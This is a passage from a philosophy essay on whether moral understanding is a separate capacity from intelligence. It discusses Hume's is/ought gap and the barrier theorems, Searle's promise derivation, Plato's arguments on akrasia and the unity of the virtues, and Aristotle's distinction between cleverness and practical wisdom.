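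The "unless" is needed because some arguments do get from an "is" to an "ought". The philosopher George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that if "ought" implies "can", then "cannot" implies "not ought". If Bacon cannot sit in two courts at once, it is not the case that he ought to. The premise is descriptive, the conclusion is normative, and the argument is valid in Russell's models. There is no world where Bacon sits in two courts at once, so he cannot be required to, whichever worlds are superb. Prior's addition of an "or" works in the same way. Once tea-drinking is common in England, the "either–or" sentence is true whichever worlds are superb. The argument for shooting New Zealanders needs no exception, because a shift in which worlds are superb can make its premises false.

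So an "ought" can follow from the facts, but only if it would hold, given those facts, under any values. This restriction is severe because a shift may select any single world as superb. "Bacon ought to have refused" could therefore follow from descriptive premises only if they ruled out every possible world in which he took the money.

### Objections to the theorem

An earlier version of the proof had no exceptions. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, aimed to show that Prior's trick works against several other plausible barriers, and to treat them all uniformly. They defined a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it was true, some change to the model would make it false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, found that "Every citizen ought to vote" does not meet this condition, because in a model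 without citizens it is true whatever the superb worlds are like. It is not descriptive either, so the proof did not cover a sentence that anyone would call moral. Vranas also showed that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", which the earlier law ruled out.

Russell's later version deals with both points. A sentence now counts as normative if a shift makes it false in at least one model, so the sentence about voting is normative, and the "unless" clause covers the step from necessity to obligation.

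Humberstone thinks that the later version concedes more to Prior than it seems to. Prior asked whether each sentence, taken singly, was moral or not, whereas Russell's theorem classifies the premises of an argument together, as a set. That may be worth doing, but it replaces the thesis Prior attacked rather than rescuing it. Humberstone also worries that the "unless" exempts too many inferences. The same method can prove a "barrier" between "Everything is F" and "Something is F", with an "unless" that exempts the obvious inference from one to the other. A theorem of this form therefore cannot show by itself that a barrier is worth having. For "ought", I think the worry is manageable, since the only plain obligations that can still be derived are obligations to do what could not have been otherwise.

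A related complaint is that the theorem is trivial, and amounts to "the conclusion does not follow unless it does". According to Humberstone, Russell replies in the book that the "unless" condition also requires the conclusion to be true in all the shifted models. But when the premises are descriptive, every shifted model is already a model of the premises, so the two conditions are equivalent. The theorem is easy to prove given the definitions, and its philosophical significance depends mostly on them.

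Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, challenge the earlier Restall–Russell proof and a similar one by Daniel Singer on this point, since both let the norms vary freely while the facts stay fixed. Some philosophers hold that certain moral claims are true by virtue of the concepts involved, for instance that it is wrong to torture someone merely for having inconvenienced you. If they are right, no legitimate model makes that claim false, so the definitions classify it as descriptive. Woods and Maguire add that replacing the norms with a favourite octopus would let one prove a "world–octopus gap" in the same way.

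This criticism also applies to the later theorem, which likewise allows any selection of worlds to be superb. Clarke would have made the same criticism, since he would have rejected a model in which letting the innocent die is superb, just as he would have rejected one in which two and three make six. The theorem would give him no reason to believe that facts and values vary independently, because its models assume that they do. Woods and Maguire grant that there is a purely logical gap, since "wrong" is not a logical term, but they find it rather uninteresting.

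Pigden's review, published in November 2025, calls the book brilliant. He has criticisms, "some friendly, some less so", but puts them off until more philosophers have read it. He does insist on a limit to what the theorem can show. Many philosophers believe that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones, so two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Pigden argues that this is compatible with Hume's law, because a statement that connects certain facts to a certain duty might be necessarily true but would not be a truth of logic.

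### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap with an argument that has nothing to do with idle words:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills in the steps with what he takes to be facts and definitions. Saying these words counts as promising in English, provided the speaker is serious, is not acting in a play, and so on. To promise is by definition to place oneself under an obligation. Other things being equal, someone who promises is under that obligation, and people ought to do what they are obliged to do.

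The phrase "other things being equal" seems to be a hidden value judgement. Searle answers that we need to weigh reasons only if somebody has a reason why Jones should not pay, and often nobody does. He adds that we could move the phrase into the conclusion, because "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement. This seems right, and critics would do better to challenge another part of his argument.

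The usual reply is that the derivation relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle considers this principle as empty as "triangles have three sides", because it only spells out what a promise is. He says it is a separate question whether we should have the institution of promising at all. His critics can then ask what "promise" means in step 2. An anthropologist might report that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. The report is entirely factual, but it doesn't follow that Jones ought to pay. Searle objects that this is a different argument, about what people believe, and doesn't refute his own.

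I don't think that is enough. Imagine a society in which a man who hears the words "I demand satisfaction" is thereby "honour-bound" to fight a duel. If "honour-bound" means that the local code requires him to fight, he is honour-bound, but whether he ought to fight remains open. If it means that he really ought to fight, hearing the words is not enough to make him honour-bound. Promising is a much better institution than duelling, but not because of any fact about English usage, and the definitions work in the same way. Sikora (1975) replies along these lines, accepting that a promise creates at least some obligation but denying that we can establish on purely factual grounds that anyone has made a promise.

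Searle was not persuaded. According to Jaggar (1974), Searle's article provoked many attempted refutations, and a few years later he published a revised version in his book *Speech Acts*. A barrier theorem cannot settle the matter either, because Searle's opponents would first have to show that he is wrong about the definition of promising. If he is right, we should exclude every model in which Jones says the words, other things are equal and Jones has no duty to pay. As Woods and Maguire observe of Singer's version, a mere report of what Jones said then counts as an ethical claim.

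### The gap between the past and the future

The other gaps that Gillian Russell proves by the same method help show what a logical gap between "is" and "ought" would tell us about minds. Bertrand Russell, the early twentieth-century logician, observed that no number of particular claims entails a general one. The proof of this gap changes a model by adding things to it. Pigden illustrates this with the Cambridge spies, a group of British officials who worked for the Soviet Union. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many spies we add. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model that contains only those two, and becomes false when we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain.

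Hume argued that nothing about the past entails anything about the future. To prove a version of this, Russell swaps the actual future for another possible one. "The sun has risen every day so far" stays true after the swap, but "The sun will rise tomorrow" may become false. This barrier also has an exception, since anything true at all times in every possible world will be true tomorrow.

Pigden points out that nobody infers from these results that claims about the future are not really factual. He concludes that Hume's law does not support non-cognitivism, since the reasons for the gap are essentially the same in each case.

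The same argument applies to mental capacities. A farmer who remembers forty harvests cannot deduce the next one from them, but she predicts it with the same intelligence that helped her understand them. Similarly, the fact that an "ought" cannot be deduced from an "is" is not, by itself, evidence that intelligence and moral understanding are separate capacities.

A follower of Hume can reasonably reply that the farmer will find out whether she was right. If the crop fails, she can change her methods, and this is how a single capacity for learning from experience comes to serve for both past and future. Someone who sees nothing wrong with taking bribes gets no such correction. Bacon could observe the anger of the litigants, the damage to the courts and his own disgrace, but a person could accept all of those observations and still deny that he ought to have refused the money. The barrier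 theorems do not bear on this difference. Woods and Maguire note that even if everyone accepted a logical version of Hume's law, it would leave open whether descriptive evidence can count for or against an ethical claim.

The difference is real, but it does not establish the Humean's conclusion that moral understanding is a separate capacity, because observation does not test arithmetic either. If someone puts two apples with three and counts four, we conclude that she miscounted or dropped one. Yet arithmetic clearly requires intelligence, and Clarke compared morals with arithmetic, not farming. Even the farmer relies on something she has not observed, because her past successes do not entail that her methods will work next year.

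The Humean can reply that denying a sum leads to contradiction, while denying that Bacon did wrong does not. Here Hume's law does count against Clarke's comparison of injustice with contradiction. If the repaired law is correct, someone who grants every fact about the bribes and still denies that Bacon ought to have refused them has not contradicted himself. If he is mistaken, he may be failing to see something, as Price would say, or to feel something, as Hume would.

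## Plato: virtue as knowledge of what is good

Plato's Socrates holds that virtue is knowledge, a view philosophers call Socratic intellectualism. He would say Bacon failed to see that the bribe was a bad bargain for Bacon himself. The view rules out akrasia, the Greek term for acting against one's own judgement of what is best, although most people think they have done that many times.

The best-known argument for this view comes near the end of Plato's *Protagoras*. Protagoras was a sophist, a travelling teacher who charged fees and promised to make young men good. Socrates asks him whether wisdom, temperance, courage, justice and holiness are five names for one thing. Protagoras answers that they are different parts of virtue, as the eyes and nose are different parts of a face. He thinks courage differs most from the rest, because many unjust and ignorant people are very brave. Socrates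 tries to refute this by discussing pleasure.

### Overcome by pleasure

Most people, according to Socrates, think of knowledge as a slave that fear, love or pleasure can drag about. A man knows that he should not have another drink, but pleasure overcomes him and he has it. Socrates argues that this description makes no sense:

1. Pleasure is the good and pain is the bad. People call drunkenness bad only because it leads to disease and poverty, which are painful, and they call surgery good only because it leads to health.
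2. People say that a man often does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him.
3. But "pleasure" and "the good" are two names for one thing. So they are saying that he does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him.
4. This good must be smaller than the bad that comes with it, or he would have made no mistake.
5. So "being overcome" means taking a larger amount of bad in exchange for a smaller amount of good. It is absurd to suppose that anyone does this knowingly.
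6. He must therefore have misjudged the amounts. Things look larger when they are near than when they are far away, and this applies to pleasures and pains too.
7. The cure for such errors is an art of measurement, which is a kind of knowledge.
8. So what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance, and "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil", as W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato puts it.

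An example with invented numbers shows how step 6 might work. Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 3 to a runner, being fit for a race four days later is worth 10, and he cannot have both. Suppose also that a good's apparent size is its value divided by its distance in days, counting today as day one.

| | True value | How it looks ten days before the evening | How it looks on the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
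| Drinking | 3 | 3 ÷ 11 = 0.27 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| Being fit for the race | 10 | 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |

The runner resolves ten days ahead to stay sober, drinks when the evening comes, and regrets it on the morning of the race. Socrates mentions this habit of changing our minds as a sign that appearances mislead us. Someone with the art of measurement would correct for distance in time and get the same values, 3 and 10, on every day of the fortnight.

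On this account the runner never acted against his judgement, because he always chose what looked larger to him at the time. This explains a broken resolution well, but it is less convincing about a man who says "this is a mistake" while pouring the drink.

### Courage and the unity of the virtues

Socrates had already tried to connect courage with knowledge by pointing out that trained divers go down into wells more boldly than untrained ones. Protagoras replied, correctly, that even if all brave people are bold, it doesn't follow that all bold people are brave. Socrates tries again with the argument about pleasure.

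If nobody goes towards what he believes to be bad, then brave men and cowards alike go only towards what they think they can face. Yet brave men are willing to go to war and cowards are not. Protagoras agrees that going to war is honourable, that whatever is honourable is good, and that whatever is good is pleasant. So a coward who stays at home refuses the better and pleasanter course, which he would not do if he knew it was better. His cowardice is ignorance of what he should and should not fear. Courage is the opposite of cowardice, so it must be wisdom about the same thing. Protagoras grows reluctant and falls silent, but finally concedes that the most ignorant people cannot be the bravest.

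The weak point is the claim that war is pleasant. Socrates said earlier that military service is painful but good, because it brings power, wealth and safety for cities. A soldier who dies in the first charge enjoys none of these. If only a person's own pleasure counts, the coward who ran away may have measured his pleasures and pains correctly.

Scholars also disagree about how closely Socrates thinks the virtues are united. In the early 1970s Terry Penner argued that the names of the virtues all refer to a single state of the soul, the knowledge of good and bad, which makes people act bravely in battle and justly in court. Gregory Vlastos argued that Socrates means only that anyone who has one virtue has them all. The virtues would then be distinct but inseparable, like a triangle's equal sides and equal angles. Socrates' conclusion that a certain kind of wisdom *is* courage favours Penner.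 But in other dialogues he calls courage and piety parts of virtue, which would be odd if each were the whole of it.

Both readings rule out Protagoras's brave scoundrel. On Penner's reading, virtue is a single capacity, which the scoundrel lacks. Vlastos's reading allows that courage may include something besides knowledge, such as steadiness under fire, as long as nobody has courage without the other virtues.

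### A single scale of value

Many readers doubt that Socrates believes step 1. He argues against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, in the *Gorgias* and the *Republic*. Protagoras resists it at first, saying that some pleasant things are not good. Wilburn (2016) attributes the hedonism to the majority and to Protagoras, which would mean Socrates is arguing from his opponents' premises. In that case he has shown only that hedonists should not believe in akrasia, unless something else can replace pleasure in the argument.

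Pasnau (2021), in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, argues that if two options differed only in how much they contained of some one good, choosing the one with less would be unintelligible, whether or not that good is pleasure. For example, if a nurse about to take your blood offered you either a needle you would hardly feel or a painful one that worked no better, it would be unintelligible to choose the painful one, because it has no advantage.

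Pasnau says that the argument requires value to be homogeneous, meaning all of one kind, and not just measurable in a common unit. Everything in the shops has a price, yet a man may find shoes irresistible even though he knows he would do better to spend the money on something else. Shoes have an appeal for him that groceries lack, and it would disappear if he saw both as mere quantities of the same thing.

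This also affects the kind of absurdity in step 5. *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure* (Wolfsdorf, 2006) reads the passage as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a claim by drawing an absurd consequence from it. Pasnau doubts that Socrates could derive an outright contradiction without assuming that people always choose what they judge to be better, which is the point at issue. The absurdity is psychological, because someone who saw all goods as amounts of one thing would have no intelligible motive for taking less.

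So the argument works without hedonism, but few people see all value as the same. People love different things, such as chocolate or philosophical conversation, and even someone who agrees in theory that only the quantity of value matters may forget this when offered chocolate. Pasnau concludes that the argument rules out akrasia only for people wise enough to see the sameness of value in every choice they make. Socrates does make a broader claim, that nobody who knows *or believes* that something else is better will do the worse thing. But he also says that giving in to oneself is nothing but ignorance, which sounds more like an explanation of akrasia than a denial that it happens.

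Even a single scale may not be enough. A hungry child who can have one apple now or two in an hour may take the one, while agreeing that two are better. All three are apples, so she isn't tempted by a different kind of good. Socrates would say that the later apples look smaller to her, but a misleading appearance can persist after we correct our belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Pasnau uses the illusion to show how a ruler settles what we believe. But even if the child believes that two apples are better, the way they look to her may still affect what she does.

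Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras*, defends Socrates on this point. A person may strongly want to do the wrong thing, but if she knows how good each option is regardless of how near it is, it is at least plausible that she will act on that knowledge. This defence relies on a high standard for knowledge, which risks ruling out every possible counterexample. The Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming, whom Pasnau quotes, held that people who "know" but do not act do not yet know.

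To avoid this, we need a test of knowledge that does not depend on what the person does. We could ask the runner how much each option is worth on several different days, including the evening itself. If he answers 3 and 10 every time and drinks anyway, Socrates has to explain why those consistent answers don't count as knowledge. Hume, who thought that choosing what we know to be the lesser good involves no error of reason, would expect to find such runners.

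### The expert who errs on purpose

Plato's *Hippias Minor* is about a problem with treating virtue as a skill, which is that it should then be possible to misuse it. The sophist Hippias, who is proud of his arithmetic, agrees that he could give a false answer to "What is three times seven hundred?" every time if he wanted to, whereas an ignorant man who meant to lie might say 2,100 by accident. So the person best at arithmetic is also the most reliable liar about it. Similarly, someone who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than someone who cannot go any faster, and a doctor who harms patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake.

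Hippias accepts examples of this kind until Socrates comes to justice. If justice is a power or a kind of knowledge, then the just soul is the one most able to act either well or badly. So the person who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. By this reasoning, a learned judge who knowingly sells his verdicts is more just than an honest but ignorant one who misreads the law. Hippias says he cannot agree, and Socrates replies that he cannot agree with his own conclusion either.

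Callard (2022) argues in *Being Good at Being Bad* that in any activity that can go well or badly, people who break a norm intentionally are better at the activity than people who break it by accident. Callard therefore denies that Socrates is relying uncritically on a comparison with crafts, and takes his ethics to be about having a certain power, not exercising it. This fits running, since a runner who loses a race on purpose is still just as fast. It is harder to accept for justice, because a judge who could rule fairly but never does is not a just judge.

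Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, gives equal weight to Hippias's protest that we are more lenient towards people who do wrong unintentionally. Socrates says he wavers between the two positions, and Hannan argues that Socrates is looking for a way to keep both. He could do so if nobody ever did injustice voluntarily. The deliberate wrongdoer would still be the better man, but no such man would exist. Many interpreters think Socrates believed this all along and hints at it with "if there be such a man". Hannan thinks instead that the puzzle gives Socrates a reason to start believing it. Socrates then needs a kind of knowledge that, unlike arithmetic or medicine, nobody can misuse.

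Knowledge of the good might be knowledge that no one would misuse. A doctor who poisons a patient wants something medicine does not supply, such as an inheritance. But if everyone wants above all what is really good, a person who knows what that is has nothing to gain by acting against it. This argument assumes that everyone has the same ultimate goal, and it rules out harming others only if injustice is bad for the person who commits it.

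In the *Gorgias*, Socrates defends both assumptions against Polus, a young admirer of tyrants. Polus's example is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his uncle's son and the late king's young heir. Socrates replies that Archelaus did what he saw fit but not what he wanted, because people want a means only for the good it will bring, as a patient wants medicine only for health. Socrates argues that the crimes corrupted Archelaus's soul, which is worse for him than any disease of the body.

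Polus gives up his position after conceding that injustice is more shameful than illness or poverty. He may have conceded too much. As *Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* points out, someone who commits the perfect crime may have a corrupt soul and still think the riches are well worth it.

### A divided soul and the Form of the Good

In the *Republic*, Plato gives up the idea that a person always acts on a single judgement of what is best. Socrates divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that feels anger and pride. He tells the story of Leontius, who passes corpses lying beside the public executioner and wants to look at them, but is disgusted with himself for wanting to. Leontius covers his face for a while, then runs up to the bodies and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill. He looks because his appetite has its own goal, which his judgement fails to control,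 and not because he has misjudged how much he will enjoy the sight.

Pasnau notes that Plato returns to visual illusions in the last book of the *Republic* and uses them to argue that the soul has parts, since a person can be drawn to conflicting beliefs about the same object. One part of the soul can accept a measurement while another still goes by the appearance. This allows for illusions that persist after measurement, which were a problem for the *Protagoras*.

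Plato still explains wrongdoing partly by ignorance, but what people are ignorant of is now much harder to know. In Book 6 of the *Republic*, Socrates observes that many people are content to seem just, but nobody is content with things that only seem good. He says that every soul does everything for the sake of the good but cannot grasp what the good is. He argues that the good is not pleasure, because some pleasures are bad, and that people who call it knowledge have to say they mean knowledge of the good when asked which knowledge.

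Socrates declines to define the Form of the Good, the one thing that is purely and simply good, and instead compares it to the sun. The sun makes things visible and makes them grow, and the Form of the Good similarly makes other things knowable and gives them their being. On this view, truth and value have the same source, and someone who knew everything except the good would get no benefit from that knowledge.

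This is easiest to accept for things with a purpose. Nobody fully understands a pruning knife without knowing what a good one does. Geometry is a harder case. Socrates says that geometers take their figures and angles for granted and reason down to conclusions, whereas the highest kind of thinking goes back to a first principle that rests on no assumptions. So a brilliant geometer who knew nothing of the good would be lacking as a thinker, not only as a person. Socrates doesn't explain why the geometer's proofs would be less secure, and he admits that only God knows whether his picture is true.

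If Plato's view is true, complete knowledge of the facts would include knowledge of what is good, and Hume stopped examining the murder too soon.

### Bad but smart men

Book 7 of the *Republic* compares ordinary people to prisoners who have been chained facing the wall of a cave since childhood. They see only shadows, and they give prizes to whoever is quickest at making out the shadows and best at remembering which usually come first and which come together, and so can best guess what will come next. The prizewinners have plenty of instrumental intelligence, but they take it for granted that the prizes are worth winning.

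Socrates then mentions people whom others call "bad, but smart men", in Paul Shorey's translation. Their small souls see very sharply whatever interests them, but their sight serves evil, so the sharper it is, the more harm they do. Socrates says that habit and practice can produce the other virtues, but the power of thought never disappears, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on the direction it faces.

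Plato accepts that a person can have a keen intelligence and a bad character, but he does not attribute this to two separate faculties. He thinks greed and gluttony hang on the soul like lead weights and pull its gaze downwards. If someone had cut the weights away in childhood, the same faculty would have seen the higher things as keenly as it now sees the lower ones.

Plato holds that acting wisely, in private or in public, requires having seen the good. Clever wrongdoers lack wisdom because their intelligence is directed elsewhere. Moral understanding, for Plato, therefore requires the same capacity as intelligence, but that capacity must also be turned toward the good. Francis Bacon would be a good example of a clever wrongdoer. In 1620 he named a class of errors "idols of the cave" after Plato's allegory of the cave, and he was taking bribes as a judge within about a year of doing so.

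Unless such people have failed to see something real, saying that they lack wisdom is only a choice of words. If there is no Form of the Good, then "facing the wrong way" just means wanting the wrong things, and Hume could describe the same people equally well by saying that they reason superbly but lack the right feelings.

The passage also offers a different cure for ignorance. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates tells the public, with some irony, that they should send their children to the sophists, who claim to cure ignorance for a fee. In the *Republic*, he rejects the claim of teachers who say they can put knowledge into a soul, like sight into blind eyes. He compares the mind to an eye that can already see but can turn to the light only if the whole body turns. In the same way, the mind can turn towards the good only if the whole soul, including its appetites, turns with it.

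In the *Protagoras*, people pursue the wrong things because they have measured badly. The *Republic* partly reverses this explanation, since what people pursue also determines what they can see. A clever man cannot correct this by reasoning harder, because his reasoning serves the desires that need to change. Changing them takes training from childhood and then years of mathematics and philosophy. Aristotle thought Socrates' denial of akrasia contradicted the plain facts, but he also made wisdom depend on upbringing.

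Plato still thinks that knowledge governs a soul that has turned all the way round, but the end of the cave story is hard to reconcile with the *Protagoras*. Those who have climbed out of the cave do not want to go back down and govern, so the founders of the city have to compel them. Glaucon objects to Socrates that this gives them a worse life when they could have a better one. Socrates answers that the law is meant to make the whole city happy, and that just people will obey a just command.

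If these philosophers know that the other life is better for them and go down anyway, they are choosing the lesser good, which the *Protagoras* says is not in human nature. Plato can avoid this result if knowing the good includes caring about the city's good as well as one's own. But then that knowledge is very different from the art of measurement, which each philosopher could use only to calculate how much pleasure he would lose by going back.

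## Aristotle: cleverness, and why practical wisdom needs good character

Aristotle agreed with his teacher Plato that a bad man can be very intelligent, but he explained it by distinguishing two abilities. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to find and do whatever will achieve a goal, good or bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and to act on the result. A practically wise person has to be clever, because someone who never achieves her good aims is not wise. But a clever person need not be wise, since Aristotle says a bad man may reason correctly about how to get what he wants and end up with something very bad for him.

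Practical wisdom also differs from being good at theory. Aristotle says that Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers, knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves. Young people can excel at geometry, but nobody expects them to be practically wise, because they haven't had time to become familiar with particular cases. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light.

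A clever person can outgrow inexperience, but bad character is a more serious obstacle to practical wisdom. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is worth aiming at, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees this premise correctly. Pleasure and pain spoil our judgements about what to do, though not our judgement that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A man corrupted by pleasure no longer sees what he should be acting for. Aristotle writes that wickedness "causes us to be deceived about the starting-points of action".

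This gives Aristotle an answer to the *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates could not explain why the expert who errs on purpose is not the better man. Aristotle accepts that in a craft the person who errs on purpose is better, but says that in practical wisdom he is worse. A judge who knowingly sells his verdicts lacks practical wisdom rather than misusing it, because practical wisdom includes having the right aim.

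### Breaking bad news

Suppose a doctor has to tell a patient, Ruth, that her cancer has come back and is incurable. Ruth probably has about four months to live, and her daughter's wedding is eight months away.

A clever doctor wants to get through the morning without a scene or a complaint. He notices that technical language calms Ruth, so he uses plenty of it, and everything he says is true. She thanks him and goes home without realising that she is dying.

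A kind but foolish doctor cannot bear to upset her. He tells her that new treatments appear all the time, and she goes home happy. Neither she nor her daughter thinks of changing the wedding date.

A wise doctor cares about Ruth just as much. She asks Ruth what she expects to hear, tells her plainly, and then stops talking. When Ruth asks how she is likely to be in the autumn, the doctor realises Ruth is asking about the wedding, and says that in Ruth's place she would not wait that long.

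The wise doctor reads people as well as the clever one does, and she needs to. The kind doctor has what Aristotle calls natural virtue, a good disposition that a person may have from birth. He thinks children and animals have such dispositions too, and that these can do harm when reason doesn't guide them, just as a strong body that cannot see may fall heavily. Full virtue is natural virtue together with practical wisdom. So character gives the doctor the right aim, and with practical wisdom she can work out how to achieve it and what this particular conversation calls for.

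It is harder to say what the clever doctor has failed to see, since he predicted Ruth's reactions perfectly. Aristotle would say the doctor is mistaken about what matters, because he thinks a quiet morning is worth more than Ruth's chance to be at the wedding, while Hume would say he just wants a quiet morning. As with Plato's clever wrongdoers, the doctor is ignorant only if there is a truth about what is worth wanting. Aristotle believed there was, and based it on his account of a good human life.

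Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from understanding, which is the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical question. Practical wisdom goes further because it prescribes what to do. He thinks the same people tend to have both, but the distinction allows for a clever doctor who can explain exactly what was wrong with a colleague's conversation and then do the same thing himself. Hills's six abilities are closer to Aristotle's understanding than to his practical wisdom.

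### How anyone becomes good

If nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good, it is unclear how anyone could acquire either. Aristotle raises a similar puzzle in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. But it seems they would already have to be just to do just acts.

Aristotle replies that a person can write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because someone tells her what to write, without knowing any grammar. Likewise, a child can return a borrowed toy because her father tells her to. She does what a just person would do, but not yet in the way a just person would do it. To act as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character. If she does such things often enough, she comes to enjoy them and see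 their point. Aristotle compares people who would rather discuss virtue than practise it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing they are told.

So the circle is not vicious, because natural virtue and other people's instructions come before both full virtue and practical wisdom, which then develop together. Drefcinski (2025), in *Aristotle's Attainable and Attributable Phronimos*, points out that this can happen gradually, just as there is no single moment when someone learning an instrument becomes able to play it.

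The explanation assumes that the child's father has roughly the right idea of justice. Aristotle thinks that people cannot learn their ultimate ends through argument, just as mathematicians cannot learn their first assumptions that way, so a child who was brought up badly will find it hard to correct her ends by reasoning. Aristotle himself, for example, was among the greatest reasoners who ever lived, but he had grown up in a society that kept slaves, and he argued that some people are slaves by nature.

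Aristotle concludes that Socrates was right to think that nobody can have the virtues without practical wisdom, but wrong to think that the virtues are simply forms of it, because they also require trained feelings.

### Knowing and not using what one knows

Aristotle rejected Socrates' denial of akrasia, but he accepted much of Socrates' view when he explained akrasia in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

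A person can have knowledge without using it. A sleeping geometer still knows geometry, but in a different sense from one who is working on a proof. Aristotle thinks that anger and sexual desire change the body, and that people overcome by them have their knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk does.

He also divides the knowledge that leads to action into a general premise and a particular one. Someone who believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and that this is sweet, will taste it at once unless something prevents him. But suppose he has a general belief that forbids tasting, and also believes that everything sweet is pleasant and that this is sweet. If he has an appetite for sweet things, that appetite and the last two beliefs will together move him to eat. He still has the belief that forbids tasting, but he does not apply it to this particular thing.

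A fourth doctor could go wrong in this way. He believes that patients should hear the truth and goes in meaning to tell Ruth, but she smiles at him and he talks about her blood tests for ten minutes. He never stops believing that she should be told, and he is ashamed in the corridor afterwards.

This account fits people who get carried away, but Aristotle recognises another kind of akrasia, which he calls weakness, where people deliberate, reach a conclusion and then don't stick to it. Some even say they are doing wrong while they do it. Aristotle answers that saying so doesn't show they know it, because a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles and a new student can string together the phrases of a science without yet knowing it.

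We can check the comparison with a recitation. An actor who plays a physicist usually cannot answer questions about the physics. If a man pouring himself another drink can explain in his own words why he shouldn't, answer objections, and give sound advice to a friend in the same position, he is not reciting. Aristotle could still say that the man's knowledge does not control what he does at that moment, but this only restates the fact that he is pouring the drink.

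Aristotle allows that Socrates' conclusion "actually seems to result", since passion overcomes only a person's grasp of the particular case, not knowledge in the strict sense. Kraut (2018), in a *Supplement to Aristotle's Ethics*, adds that what the akratic person loses and regains cannot be practical wisdom, because being practically wise depends partly on what one does. It is an ordinary, low-level grasp of what to do. A practically wise person therefore cannot be akratic, although a clever person can.

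Aristotle compares the akratic person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the vicious person to a city that has bad laws and uses them. Akratic people tend to regret what they did, while vicious people stand by it. To decide which description fits Bacon, Aristotle would want to know whether Bacon regretted the bribes before anyone accused him.

### Whether wisdom chooses the end

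Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thinks reason helps to set our ends. He writes that virtue makes the aim right and that practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. On the reading scholars call Humean, trained feelings supply our ends and reason only works out how to achieve them. Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller defended this reading in the nineteenth century, and Jessica Moss has revived it in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and a later book. Others, including John Cooper, Terence Irwin, Richard Sorabji, David Wiggins and John McDowell, think that practical wisdom also helps to determine the end, a view that brings Aristotle closer to Plato.

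The Humean reading takes Aristotle literally, and it fits his remark that people do not learn their ultimate ends through argument. But in Ross's translation he says that practical wisdom is "the true apprehension" of the end, although the Greek may mean that practical wisdom apprehends what leads to the end. And in Book X he argues at length that contemplation is the best activity of all, which looks like reasoning about ends.

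Much depends on what counts as a means. Daniel Russell, whose account Drefcinski quotes, divides a decision into three parts. A person starts with an indefinite end, works out what it amounts to in this situation, and then finds effective means to it. All three well-meaning doctors want to do right by Ruth, but only the wise one works out that this amounts to giving her the chance to change the date. Working this out is more than finding a means, because the others were unclear about what they were trying to achieve.

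A Humean can accept this, since Hume thought the right feeling often requires a lot of reasoning first. The disagreement is about whether reason could ever reject an end that a person's upbringing has given her.

Even on the Humean reading, Aristotle is not Hume, because he thinks that wicked people are deceived about their ends themselves.

Piñeros Glasscock, in *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, argues that the sentence about virtue and wisdom does not force us to choose. Someone can say that one part of the brain regulates fear and another regulates hunger without thinking that either part works alone. Aristotle says that virtue makes our decisions right, and then that no decision is right without both virtue and practical wisdom.

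Piñeros Glasscock also thinks both sides overlook the role of reason in carrying out a decision. For example, a woman decides to offer money to her brother, who is out of work and too proud to accept help easily. She can't plan every word in advance, because what she should say depends on how he reacts. After talking to him at home for a while, she sees that it would be better to take him out to lunch first. She uses wisdom throughout the conversation, not just in deciding to offer the money.

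This helps answer Aristotle's question of why we need practical wisdom when we could take a wise person's advice, as we take a doctor's. A medicine works whether or not the patient understands it, but Piñeros Glasscock compares acting well to speaking a language. Someone who perfectly imitates the sounds of a Spanish speaker is not speaking Spanish. Similarly, someone who does a generous thing on instruction, without grasping what is good about it, is not acting generously. Hills's imagined person who followed the priest's advice may have done the right thing, but on this view did not do it as a wise person would.

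### Wise in one part of life

Aristotle thinks that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues, because practical wisdom is a single ability concerned with the whole of life. Telling Ruth the truth takes honesty, kindness and some courage, and a doctor who lacked any of these would probably handle the conversation badly.

Many modern admirers of Aristotle reject this conclusion. Drefcinski reports that Peter Geach called it "odious and preposterous", because a man can be brave and still be a glutton. Philippa Foot and Alasdair MacIntyre objected that virtues can serve wicked ends. Irwin found an inconsistency in Aristotle's own list of virtues, which includes generosity and magnificence (spending large sums well). Aristotle allows that a person can have generosity without magnificence.

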